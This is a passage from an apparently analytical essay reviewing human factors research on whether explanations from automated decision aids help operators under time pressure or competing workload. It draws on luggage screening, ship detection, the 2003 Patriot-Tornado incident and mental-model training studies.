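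The kind of mistake matters too. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency again improved hit rates more than correct rejections. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants detected the aid's errors less often under the shorter time limit. If both descriptions are right, transparency mainly helped people accept good advice, while time pressure made them worse at catching bad advice. The controller with twenty seconds might then approve good turns more readily when the aid's reasoning is on the screen, but still be more likely to miss the storm than a controller with two minutes.

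### A good aid and no explanation

Designers can also try to protect hurried operators by making the aid very reliable. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) reports two experiments in which participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. One experiment varied the time pressure from trial to trial, and the other between blocks of trials.

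When time was short, participants working alone became worse at telling images with a target from images without one. The aid prevented this decline even though it came with no explanation, whereas greater transparency had not protected performance from time pressure in the vehicle task.

The aid did not achieve this by helping people search. Participants had to move a mouse over the image to uncover it, which let the researchers measure how much they inspected. They inspected less when they had the aid and when they were in a hurry. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the aid without checking thoroughly. But they didn't follow it completely, and people using the aid always performed worse than the aid would have alone. In terms of the condition for checking, *p* was so high that the participants' own judgement lowered performance overall.

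If the operator of a reliable aid contributes nothing except occasionally rejecting its correct advice, time pressure can do little further harm. In an experiment that scores every error equally, the best policy would be to leave the operator out. At work, some rare errors may be so serious that even a poor check is worthwhile, or a fault may suddenly make the aid unreliable. But an operator who normally follows the aid without looking closely is poorly placed to notice either.

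### A moderately good aid

A similar experiment on airport security had a less reassuring result. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) analysed data from 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Some had 5 seconds per bag and others had 10. They saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then again uncovered it with a mouse. For half the bags, an aid showed a red signal for a threat or a green one for no threat, and it was right 85% of the time.

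Participants with 10 seconds judged 90.4% of the bags correctly, compared with 83.7% for those with 5 seconds. With less time, missed weapons increased more than false alarms. Some of this may come from the scoring, which treated running out of time the same as declaring the bag safe. But hurried participants also searched bags without a weapon less thoroughly, so they were declaring bags safe on less evidence.

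The aid didn't reduce the effect of time pressure, and overall people were slightly less accurate with it than without it (86.3% against 88.3%). The aid itself was 85% accurate, which was between participants' scores at the two time limits. Copying it would have lowered accuracy for participants with 10 seconds and raised it a little for those with 5 seconds, but there was no sign that the hurried participants depended on it more.

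The aid's red and green signals also deserved different treatment. In each block of 60 bags, half of which contained a weapon, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon. A green signal was right 22 times out of 23, but a red one only 29 times out of 37. Someone with a few extra seconds would have caught far more of the aid's mistakes by examining the bags it marked red. But if missing a weapon is much worse than searching a harmless bag by hand, the green signals need attention as well. Weapons are much rarer at a real airport, so most alarms there would be false.

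Rieger and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments by Rice and others, in which extreme time pressure made people rely more on a highly reliable aid, which limited the drop in performance. The time limits in those experiments were much shorter and may have left people little choice but to rely on the aid. In the luggage task, the aid was only moderately reliable and the search was fairly easy, so it was reasonable not to rely on the aid too much. Salatino and colleagues describe another luggage experiment by Rieger and Manzey, with limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. Time pressure again reduced performance with or without an aid, and participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations.

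In the 2021 study, 70% of the bags with a weapon had it in the same quarter of the image. When people had 10 seconds to search, they found weapons equally often in that quarter and elsewhere. With 5 seconds, they were nearly five percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in the usual quarter. They didn't need to be told about the pattern for it to guide their search. Knowing where to look first becomes more valuable when there isn't time for a complete check, but it also makes people more likely to miss a danger in an unusual place. The controller who checks climbing aircraft first faces a similar trade-off.

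### Do hurried people rely on advice more?

Researchers often assume that time pressure makes people rely more on outside help. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this assumption to test a new measure of reliance on AI. Programmers in the study had either one hour or four to build a web application, and a valid measure was expected to give the one-hour group higher scores. But an hour of programming is very different from a few seconds at a radar display, and the luggage results show that time pressure doesn't always increase reliance, even when people have only seconds to decide.

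*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a more careful test. Online participants chose medicines for sick aliens by following logical rules from symptoms to treatments. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. It briefly explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine. The researchers measured overreliance by counting how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

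In their first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. The timers recommended 60 seconds per alien but didn't enforce it. Among people who saw the advice before deciding, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily have been chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked with timers kept much the same pace after the timers disappeared, which made the two kinds of shift more alike. If operators behave the same way, a controller might keep rushing checks after the afternoon peak.

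To avoid this, Swaroop and colleagues gave another 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either entirely with timers or entirely without them. People who saw the advice first overrelied on it significantly more when they had timers. They were also faster than people who had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, but only with timers. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate. So greater reliance let people work faster without clearly lowering average accuracy, although serious mistakes may not show up in an average.

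Every recommendation came with a reason, so the experiments can't show whether the reasons helped. They do show that a short, checkable reason doesn't stop people from accepting bad advice when a timer is running. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people use a recommendation as an anchor, a starting point they adjust from, and that hurried people stop adjusting too early.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) studied people who made an initial decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. According to Swaroop and colleagues, time pressure could raise or lower reliance on the AI, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer for the final decision, so having less time at that stage favoured their own first answer. Perhaps hurried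 people tend to keep whichever answer they already have, in which case it should matter whether they see the AI's suggestion before or after forming their own. Testing this would need an experiment that varies both the order and the time limit.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a modest rise in reliance on AI advice under time pressure. Its 28 participants assessed pathology images with help from an AI. The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to the advice, and the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when time was short. This figure includes reliance on both good and bad advice, so we can't tell from it whether the assessments got worse. By the condition for checking, people can be right to give more weight to advice when they have less time.

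Military decisions also raise the question of responsibility. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone pilots who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. The attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the rest, it would eliminate enemies but could also harm civilians or infrastructure. The participants made some decisions alone and others with a recommendation from an AI.

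They attacked in about 96%, 2% and 60% of these scenarios respectively. The researchers had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but the only factor they report affecting how often people attacked is the type of scenario. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had 4 seconds than when they had 15 (about 71 against 73, on a scale from −100 to 100), and the AI's help lowered the rating by about six points. Salatino and colleagues see the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that hurried people rely too much on automation. It is weak support, because people can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without relying on the AI.

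### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base at Ali Al Salem, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot is an air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

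The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence.

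The computer had classified the Tornado by the way it was flying. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were meant to cover the many types around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them as it descended toward its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

This crew did check the advice. But neither an incoming missile nor a friendly aircraft with failed IFF equipment replies to an IFF challenge, and the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The check could not distinguish the two here, so its *d* was close to zero, and the missing reply made the wrong classification look more convincing. An independent source could have been more useful, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through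 another battery, and had a limited picture of the other traffic in the area.

Patriot crews had learned in training to react fast, engage early and trust the system. The board found that this training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. It also found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed and the computer would have reclassified it. Waiting was therefore a better check than the IFF challenge, but a crew that believed a missile was seconds away had a strong reason not to wait, because hesitating could have killed them if the symbol had been right.

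In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered the Tornado case along with that of a US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot unit shot down on 2 April, killing the pilot. The board described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, when there are many real threats and no time to examine each one. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month of major combat. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a tiny rate of misclassification would produce some dangerous mistakes.

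The designers and trainers had prepared crews for a high *p* in the condition for checking. In airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, a symbol for an anti-radiation missile was much less likely to be right, so the case for a further check was stronger. The operators needed to know this before the symbol appeared. The Defense Science Board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better communication between units, and more involvement and control for operators, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

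A fuller explanation on the screen might not have saved the Tornado. The operators had a minute to decide, several times as long as the participants in most of these experiments, but they also had to consider their own safety. A note that the classification came only from the flight path might have prompted them to wait, or they might have disregarded it because the IFF check had seemed to confirm the threat. A crew who had practised on cases where the computer mistook descending friendly aircraft for missiles would have been better prepared to use such a note.

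### Was EASA right about urgent decisions?

The experiments don't fully support EASA's claim that end users wouldn't benefit from a real-time explanation in time-critical situations. Transparency helped in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, and they didn't find that the benefit disappeared with a 12-second limit. EASA may be right about decisions made in four or five seconds, but the experiments with limits that short didn't compare advice with and without an explanation.

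EASA's advice to keep explanations concise is more plausible, and the reading times in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* partly support it. But length isn't all that matters. The detailed screen in the vehicle task shows a lot of information, arranged so that operators can see at a glance when a symbol is missing. A sentence such as "fewest added miles" is much shorter but barely helps the controller find an error. A designer would do better to measure how long operators take to notice a wrong recommendation than to count the words in the explanation.

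Postponing the explanation makes most sense when the aid is much more reliable than a hurried person, as in Rieger and Manzey's search task. But in that case, the operator probably shouldn't have to approve each decision. If tests with realistic time limits show that operators reject more good advice than bad, and the bad advice they catch isn't dangerous enough to outweigh the good advice they reject, requiring their approval adds errors. The manufacturer could let the system act by itself or have it alert the operator early enough for a proper check, which would be better for the controller with the storm.

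## What changes when the operator has other work to do?

When an operator faces a deadline, the problem with reading an explanation is the seconds it takes. The controller in the afternoon peak has time to read one, but also has a dozen other aircraft to separate. Reading takes attention away from those aircraft, and the controller may have to neglect one of them to do it.

Other work also interrupts checks. A controller who stops comparing the proposed turn with the traffic to answer a pilot has to remember where to resume. A few short interruptions can ruin a check even if the controller has enough total time for it.

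### Why the form of an explanation matters

Some pairs of tasks interfere with each other much more than others. Most people can listen to the news while driving, but nobody can safely read a newspaper at the wheel. The psychologist Christopher Wickens explained such differences with multiple resource theory, which he has developed since about 1980. The theory holds that people have several partly separate supplies of attention, and that two tasks interfere more if they draw on the same supplies. Wickens separates these supplies along four dimensions.

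- Stage: perceiving and thinking draw on different resources from carrying out a response.
- Code: positions and directions draw on different resources from words.
- Sense: seeing draws on different resources from hearing.
- Type of vision: reading fine detail draws on different resources from the peripheral vision that people use to keep their bearings.

Wickens also used the theory to predict how much two tasks will interfere with each other. He added the total demand of the tasks to a measure of how much they use the same resources. Two easy tasks can therefore share a resource without much interference, while two very hard ones can interfere even if they share little.

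Suppose the aid has to tell the controller that traffic overhead rules out a climb.

| Form | What the controller has to do | What it competes with |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in a window beside the radar display | Look away, read, and keep the words in mind | Watching the traffic and understanding radio calls |
| A bar above B's symbol on the radar display | Notice it while looking at B | Watching the traffic, but only for a moment |
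| A spoken phrase | Listen and understand | Radio calls |

The sentence disrupts the controller's other work the most because the controller can't look at the window and the traffic at the same time, and reading also interferes with listening to the radio. The bar also needs vision, but it is less disruptive because the controller is already looking at B and doesn't have to read anything.

Speech leaves the eyes free, which could help a drone pilot who is watching a video feed. It suits an air traffic controller less well, because a voice from the aid could drown out a pilot's reply. Speech also arrives whether or not the listener is ready, and the listener can't glance back at it a minute later. In US Army research on piloting drones, giving information by ear reduced the interference between tasks but didn't eliminate it. The researchers suspected that handling the camera images took so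 much thought that using a second sense made little difference.

The system could also use touch. Sklar and Sarter (1999) found that vibrations were particularly useful for alerting people who were busy with a visual task. A vibration can signal that a proposal has arrived, but it can't easily convey to the controller why B should turn.

### The vehicle task with a second task

The University of Western Australia group tested transparency with competing work in *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, 2023). Participants chose uninhabited vehicles with advice from an automated aid, with and without a second task that had no automated support. The second task made them use the aid's advice less accurately, slowed their decisions and raised their workload.

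The more transparent screen helped participants use the advice more accurately when they had only the vehicles to deal with. When they also had the other task, the screen made them quicker to decide, more trusting of the aid and more inclined to agree with it. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft report no improvement in accuracy for this condition, and conclude that people with competing work relied more on the aid when it was highly transparent.

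Suppose that a shift like this leaves a busy person's sensitivity at 1.81 but moves their bias from −0.25 to −0.39, figures borrowed from the group's 2024 experiment for illustration. The hit rate would rise from about 88% to 90%, and the correct rejection rate would fall from about 74% to 70%. With an aid that is right three times out of four, this person would choose correctly about 85% of the time instead of 84%. A manufacturer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a small improvement, even though the operator was no better at telling good advice from bad and accepted more bad advice.

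This is a worse result for transparency than under the 12-second deadline, where the detailed screen still improved accuracy. Perhaps people can give the screen their full attention for 12 seconds, but never do while they have a second task. The two results come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. Another version of the vehicle task provides some support for an explanation based on attention. Participants who were good at controlling their attention used the advice more accurately when the screen was more transparent, but those who were worse at it didn't benefit.

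### Finding the hostile ship

A single task can also fill a person's capacity if it requires them to remember a lot. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) analysed results from 126 of the 128 people they recruited online, who did not need naval experience. Each participant steered a ship on a simple radar-like display that showed six other ships. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. The other five followed their own courses.

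All the ships moved whenever the participant did. To find the hostile one, participants had to try different directions and watch how each ship responded. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so a single response proved little. Participants could answer after five moves or go on for up to 35. They had no deadline, but they had to remember the recent behaviour of six ships.

Participants completed eight trials alone, 16 with an aid and then two more alone. From the sixth move on, the aid highlighted the ship it ranked as most likely to be hostile. It ranked the ships by counting, after each move, how often each one had moved as a hunter or a shadower would. Half of the participants also saw a sentence below the ships giving the reason, for instance that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

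With the aid, people identified both the ship and its behaviour in 75% of trials, compared with about half for people working alone in the group's earlier studies. They also needed fewer moves with the aid, about 16 instead of 20. The stated reason made almost no difference.

| Measure | Without the reason | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the aid | 86% | 88% |
| Agreement when the aid was wrong | 68% | 74% |
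| Moves before answering | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 5.5 |

People who saw the reason trusted the aid more, but they didn't use it any more accurately. They also accepted more of its mistakes, though only the difference in trust was statistically significant.

The aid was right 87% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying its choice of ship. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which also required them to name the behaviour. But the published rates imply that in 100 trials they rejected about nine of the aid's 87 right suggestions and only about four of its 13 wrong ones. After rejecting a wrong suggestion, they still had to pick the right ship from the other five. Under the previous section's condition for checking, their own judgement lowered the score.

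### Why did the reason make no difference?

Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering the ships' movements left participants too little capacity to read and use the sentence giving the reason. They found that participants noticed it, since the average pause between moves rose from 1.7 to 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, with no comparable rise in the other group. But the sentence was about 15 words long, and most adults need more than three seconds to read that many, so many participants probably skimmed or skipped it. It was also some distance from the ships, and the researchers suspect that people decided it wasn't worth looking at repeatedly.

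This account fits multiple resource theory, but the experiment didn't test it, because every participant had the same memory task. One way to test it would be to draw each ship's recent track on the screen, so that participants no longer had to remember it. If the reason then helped, memory load would probably be why it hadn't helped before.

The aid's reason may also have given people too little information. Once participants had picked the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time with or without the reason, so they could apparently see for themselves what a highlighted ship was doing. The reason also left out the other five ships. If the runner-up had matched on 12 of the last 15 moves, the aid's choice was close to a guess, and participants had no way of knowing that.

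The count of matching moves could have helped participants judge whether a suspect was hostile, if they knew how to interpret it. A hostile ship carried out its plan on about three moves in four, so a suspect that had matched on only seven of 15 deserved some doubt. To recognize this, participants would have had to know how often hostile ships deviated and compare that with the count, while steering and watching six ships. A naval intelligence officer might do this routinely, but a beginner with three practice trials probably won't. Patton and colleagues list their participants' inexperience among the study's limits.

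The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because with about 63 people in each group it had roughly an even chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Still, the results give designers little reason to expect that a sentence at the bottom of a demanding display will help much.

### Busy operators check less

An air traffic controller separating a dozen aircraft needs the conflict aid more than a colleague separating two, but has less attention left to check its proposals. The aid therefore influences decisions more in heavy traffic, when the controller is also less likely to notice its mistakes.

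Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 how strong this effect can be. They used a flight simulation of the kind that *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* describes, in which people without pilot training do several cockpit-like tasks at once. Forty participants kept a marker on target by hand and managed the fuel while automation monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions, and they were supposed to step in whenever the automation missed one. The automation caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either about 87% or about 56%, and switched between the two rates every ten minutes for the others.

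After about 20 minutes of watching gauges alongside other tasks, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing malfunctions it missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected these failures very well, however reliable the automation was. So they knew what a malfunction looked like, and more explanation of the gauges would have taught them little. They missed failures in the first case because they were attending to the other tasks.

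The controller could fail in the same way, approving the turn without checking the weather despite knowing that the aid ignores storms. Knowing the aid's limits helps only if the operator checks what the aid leaves out, and a heavy workload can prevent that check even when the operator knows the limits fully.

Loft and colleagues point out that operators may check the aid's advice as little as possible to manage their workload, so checking less isn't necessarily careless. The controller may well prevent more harm by skipping the check for two level aircraft and spending the time on other traffic. The strategy goes wrong when the controller also skips the check for climbing aircraft, where the aid is much weaker.

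Automation can also add work when the operator is already busy. Researchers call automation clumsy when it makes the easy parts of a job easier and the hard parts harder. For example, a flight computer may reduce the pilots' work during a quiet cruise but need reprogramming when the runway changes shortly before landing. Explanations can be clumsy in the same way, because unusual conflicts are likely to need the longest ones and may well occur when traffic is already difficult.

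### What happens when automation does more

If explanations take too much attention, designers could free some of it by automating more tasks. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey examined the effects of automating more in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, though the evidence on workload was weaker. But people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

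The damage was most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. An aid that only marked A and B as a conflict would be safer, because the controller would still have to look at the traffic, and perhaps the storm, to find a solution. An aid that also proposes the turn saves the controller the work of finding a solution, including looking at the traffic.

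The researchers grouped results by whether they were statistically significant, so the analysis shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. It also doesn't show whether better displays could undo the damage. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a possible "free lunch", in which operators keep the benefits of automation while transparency restores the awareness they would otherwise lose. The experiments on busy operators suggest this is optimistic.

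In the last two trials of the hostile-ship experiment, participants knew they no longer had the aid. They did worse than in the first eight trials, before they had used it. The researchers had hoped that watching a highlighted ship would teach people what hostile behaviour looked like. Participants who had seen the aid's reasons were right in 50% of the final trials, against 39% for the others, but the difference could easily have been chance.

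### Quiet shifts

A controller with two aircraft at three in the morning can spend a minute reading the aid's full explanation with little risk to the traffic, but may not be ready to judge it. Someone who has had nothing to do for an hour may have stopped following the traffic, and an explanation of why aircraft B should turn left is hard to judge without knowing what is to its left.

People don't always notice that this has happened. Researchers at Macquarie University asked people to drive about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. According to Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*, drivers using automation rated their own situation awareness higher than those driving without it, but were worse at recognising hazards and travelled further before they reacted. At 60 km/h, that drive would take six minutes, so the problem can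 develop without a long, dull shift. It would be unwise to let such drivers decide whether they need more information.

People may also have less attention available when a job demands little of them. Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed this in their theory of malleable attentional resources, which holds that capacity shrinks to fit an easy task and may be too small when demand suddenly rises. If they are right, a controller with little to do has less attention to spare for an explanation than you would expect from the empty screen. Either way, the display should first help the controller catch up with the traffic and then give reasons for the turn.

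Employers partly determine how busy remote vehicle supervisors are by choosing how many vehicles to assign to each person. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, published estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12. Much of the disagreement arises because most experiments mixed watching vehicles with intervening, and the interventions varied in length and difficulty.

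A simple formula from research on robots, by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, shows why length matters so much:

number of vehicles = (time a vehicle can run unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a vehicle needs 10 seconds of attention and then runs alone for 50 seconds, one operator can handle six vehicles. If reading an explanation adds five seconds to each intervention, the result drops to 4.3, so the operator can handle only four. If the explanation also led to better decisions, and each vehicle then ran alone for 80 seconds, the operator could handle six again. The formula assumes that vehicles need attention one at a time and that switching between them takes no time or effort, so real limits are probably lower.

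### A theory of too much explanation

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, use a mathematical model to explain why the same explanation can help in one situation and do harm in another. Their main variable is autonomy, meaning a person's sense of being in control of a decision, and they don't model accuracy directly. In their view, an explanation makes people question their own reasoning, which uses working memory. If it uses too much, people feel less in control and eventually stop working with the AI.

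The trend in autonomy depends on the amount of information *I*:

*μ*(*I*) = *μ*<sub>0</sub> − *βI* − *γI*²

Here *μ*<sub>0</sub> is how fast autonomy grows without explanation. The second term is the ordinary burden of information, and the third makes large amounts disproportionately burdensome. If *I* stays constant, average autonomy after time *t* is its starting value multiplied by *e*<sup>*μ*(*I*)*t*</sup>. Random fluctuations in attention push each individual's autonomy above or below this average.

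Suppose *μ*<sub>0</sub> is 0.10 per minute, and *β* and *γ* are both 0.05. One unit of information leaves average autonomy unchanged. With two units, *μ* is −0.20, and average autonomy falls to 37% of its starting value after five minutes. A person gives up when autonomy reaches a lower limit, which Margondai and Mouloua set lower for people with more working memory. They conclude that a system should give information while the user's autonomy is high and the accumulated load is low, and withhold it when the user's resources have run out.

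Simulations and earlier studies support the theory, but the simulations are weak evidence. Their equations are based on the assumptions that information lowers autonomy and that decision quality first rises and then falls as information increases, so the simulations can't show that people behave this way. In the simulations, varying the amount of information worked better than always giving the most or always giving the least. This is unsurprising, because a policy that allows the amount to vary also allows it to stay fixed, so the best such policy does at least as well as any fixed one under the same assumptions.

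The earlier studies that Margondai and Mouloua cite don't settle the matter either. In one, physicians achieved 55% performance with explanations of a whole model and 81% to 87% with explanations of single cases. This large difference is between two kinds of explanation and could arise without any overload. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos for the rise and fall in decision quality, but it mainly compared ways of making people think before they accept advice.

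The vehicle task results also fit the theory poorly. Margondai and Mouloua list slower responses and declining acceptance of the AI's recommendations as signs that an overloaded person is disengaging. But when participants had a second task to do, those who saw more of the aid's reasoning decided faster and were more inclined to agree with it. Overloaded people may give up on an aid, but they can also start accepting its proposals without examining them. The second response is more dangerous if the aid is wrong, and harder to notice because the work seems to be going smoothly.

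A designer can take the advice to explain a system while people have capacity to spare, such as before a task begins, without accepting the rest of the theory. In the first experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants steered a simulated ship clear of collisions with the help of an imperfect aid. Some received instructions beforehand on which features of the situation the aid used to make its recommendations. This group followed the aid's advice more often and performed better without having to read its reasons while steering, though that doesn't mean they caught more of its mistakes.

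## Can operators learn what they need before or after the critical moment?

Most of what a full explanation contains is the same for every conflict. The controller's aid, for example, never has weather data, and it always weighs delay against distance in the same way. A controller could learn this in a classroom, without taking attention away from the traffic.

The human factors researcher Christopher Miller has proposed spreading explanation over time. He observes that people increasingly instruct automated systems long before the systems act, and often from somewhere else. They set goals and limits while planning, and the system then works within those limits, perhaps too fast for anyone to follow. If people do their part earlier, much of the explanation can come earlier too. During training and planning, operators would learn how the system behaves. They would then get brief information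 during operation and review the details afterwards.

In 2023, Endsley drew a related distinction between transparency, which supports situation awareness in real time, and explanation, which builds the operator's mental model over time. The controller has to know immediately that the aid recommends turning B left, but can learn over months when it tends to recommend a turn rather than a climb. An explanation that comes too late for one decision may still improve the next one.

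### The same conflict at three moments

Suppose the controller's employer adopts Miller's proposal. Planning has its own row in the table because a briefing can cover conditions that nobody knew about during training.

| Moment | What the controller learns | What the controller does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before: training | The aid uses radar, flight plans and forecast wind, but no weather radar. It makes more mistakes when an aircraft is climbing or descending. | Practises on recorded conflicts, some of them with storms |
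| Before: shift briefing | Storms will probably build up over the ridge after three o'clock. | Expects some unusable turns near the ridge |
| During: the proposal | "B left 20. Climb blocked. Weather not checked." | Looks left of B, sees the storm and has B descend instead |
| After: review | A replay with the storm and the aid's other options. Descending B was a close second. | Learns that the next option on the list is often worth a look |

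The message on the screen is only eight words long because controllers have already learned in training what it means. Without that training, a controller might take "weather not checked" to mean the aid was still checking.

If the aid allowed it, the controller could mark the ridge as closed to turns for the afternoon at the briefing. This would be better than a warning because the aid would then never propose the turn toward the storm. However, somebody would have to move the closed area when the storm moved, which would add work during a busy shift.

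The plan depends on controllers remembering their training and thinking of it at the right moment.

### A control panel from *Star Trek*

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) reports the best-known experiments on whether it helps to know how a device works. Forty people were taught to use a very simple panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two buttons and four indicator lights. Their goal was to make one of the lights flash.

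Half of the participants first studied a short description and a diagram of what was inside the device, which the researchers called a device model. They learned that the panel fired the phasers, or energy weapons, of the starship *Enterprise*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and the selector determined which accumulator supplied the phasers. The other participants did not study this model. Both groups then learned the same ten procedures step by step, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took two tests immediately afterwards and another about a week later.

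| Measure | With the device model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 79% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken when one was possible, after a week | 48% | 16% |

The shortcuts were possible because the researchers had included unnecessary steps in some of the procedures. If the booster's light stayed off, no power could reach either accumulator, so there was no point in setting the selector and pressing a button. Participants who knew the path of the power could work this out.

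Learning the device model took 1,141 seconds on average but saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so training time alone would not have justified teaching it. The benefit came later, when people remembered more and worked faster.

The model also led to some mistakes. Participants who had studied it were more likely to give up without pressing the firing button, because they had wrongly concluded that the phasers couldn't fire. The others usually pressed the button and found out whether the phasers would fire. Similarly, a controller who reasons from a half-understood model of the aid could skip a check that a less knowledgeable colleague would make out of habit.

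### Which knowledge helped?

Kieras and Bovair thought the model helped because people could use it to infer the procedures. They tested this by asking ten more people to find the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. The five with the model needed 7.4 control movements on average to find their first procedure, which required at least seven. Four of the five without it began with a procedure that required five movements, but needed 26 on average to find it. Some of them tried the controls from left to right. Others decided the device was behaving at random, or that the experimenters were tricking them.

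The *Star Trek* story might simply have made the task more interesting, so Kieras (1984) separated the story from the information about the controls in an experiment with 30 people, described in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. One group read about the imaginary physics of phasers, including antimatter and "energon rings", but not about which control affected which component. Another group learned exactly how the controls and components were connected, with dull names such as "buffer" and "pulser" and no story.

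| What participants learned | Average number of actions to find a procedure |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside | 24.3 |
| The story and its physics | 17.7 |
| The connections | 6.3 |
| The connections and the story | 6.3 |

The connections made a large difference. The effect of the story was small enough to be chance.

A diagram of the connections in the controller's aid would show radar, flight plans and forecast wind going into the network, and a proposal coming out. It would show no connection from the weather radar to the network. A controller who had studied this diagram could infer that a storm never changes a proposal, and that an outdated wind forecast might spoil one, even if no instructor had mentioned either problem. Knowing the number of layers in the network, like knowing about the energon rings, would not help the controller make these inferences.

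Some of the aid's weaknesses, such as its trouble with climbing aircraft, don't follow from its connections, so the developers still have to tell the controllers about them.

According to Kieras and Bovair, a device model isn't worth learning if the device is very simple or the user already knows the procedures well. People can use a telephone without knowing how the exchange works. Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran found a similar limit in 1983, when they taught beginners to use a calculator that stores numbers in a stack. To add 3 and 4, the user enters both numbers and then presses plus. Some beginners learned only step-by-step methods, while others also learned how the stack worked. The two groups differed little on routine problems, but those who knew about the stack did better on unfamiliar ones.

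A manufacturer testing a training course could easily make the mistake of using only ordinary conflicts between level aircraft. These results suggest that in such a test, controllers who know what goes into the aid may do no better than those who don't. The test also has to include cases such as the storm, where that knowledge is most likely to be useful.

### Instructions before the task or confidence during it?

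Unlike the phaser panel and the calculator, the aid in the ship-steering task from *Transparent systems, opaque results* gave advice. Students had eight seconds to choose a turn after the advice appeared. They had learned from the collision-avoidance rules that they should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship, but the aid sometimes advised a left turn because that was better overall.

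In an earlier study, students had often refused the left turns. The aid in that study based its advice only on how far apart the ships would pass and how little the student's ship had to change course. For the first of the new experiments, the researchers added the collision rules to the aid's calculation and told all 72 students in advance that they had done so. The students could then assume there was a reason when the aid's advice broke the rule.

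| Advice followed | Earlier study | With the new aid and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to turn | 66% | 72% |
| Advice to turn left | 48% | 61% |
| Wrong advice | 85% | 68% |

The researchers conclude that the instructions substantially improved the joint performance of the students and the aid. This is less certain than the table suggests. They compared two studies with different students, and the aid changed along with the instructions, so either change could explain the improvement. The paper's introduction also gives higher figures for the earlier study, 71% for advice in general and 63% for left turns. Compared with those figures, which may cover different sets of trials, the students' willingness to follow the aid hardly changed. The paper is also inconsistent about safety, claiming in the discussion of the first experiment that the ships passed at a safer distance than before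 but reporting no difference in the general discussion.

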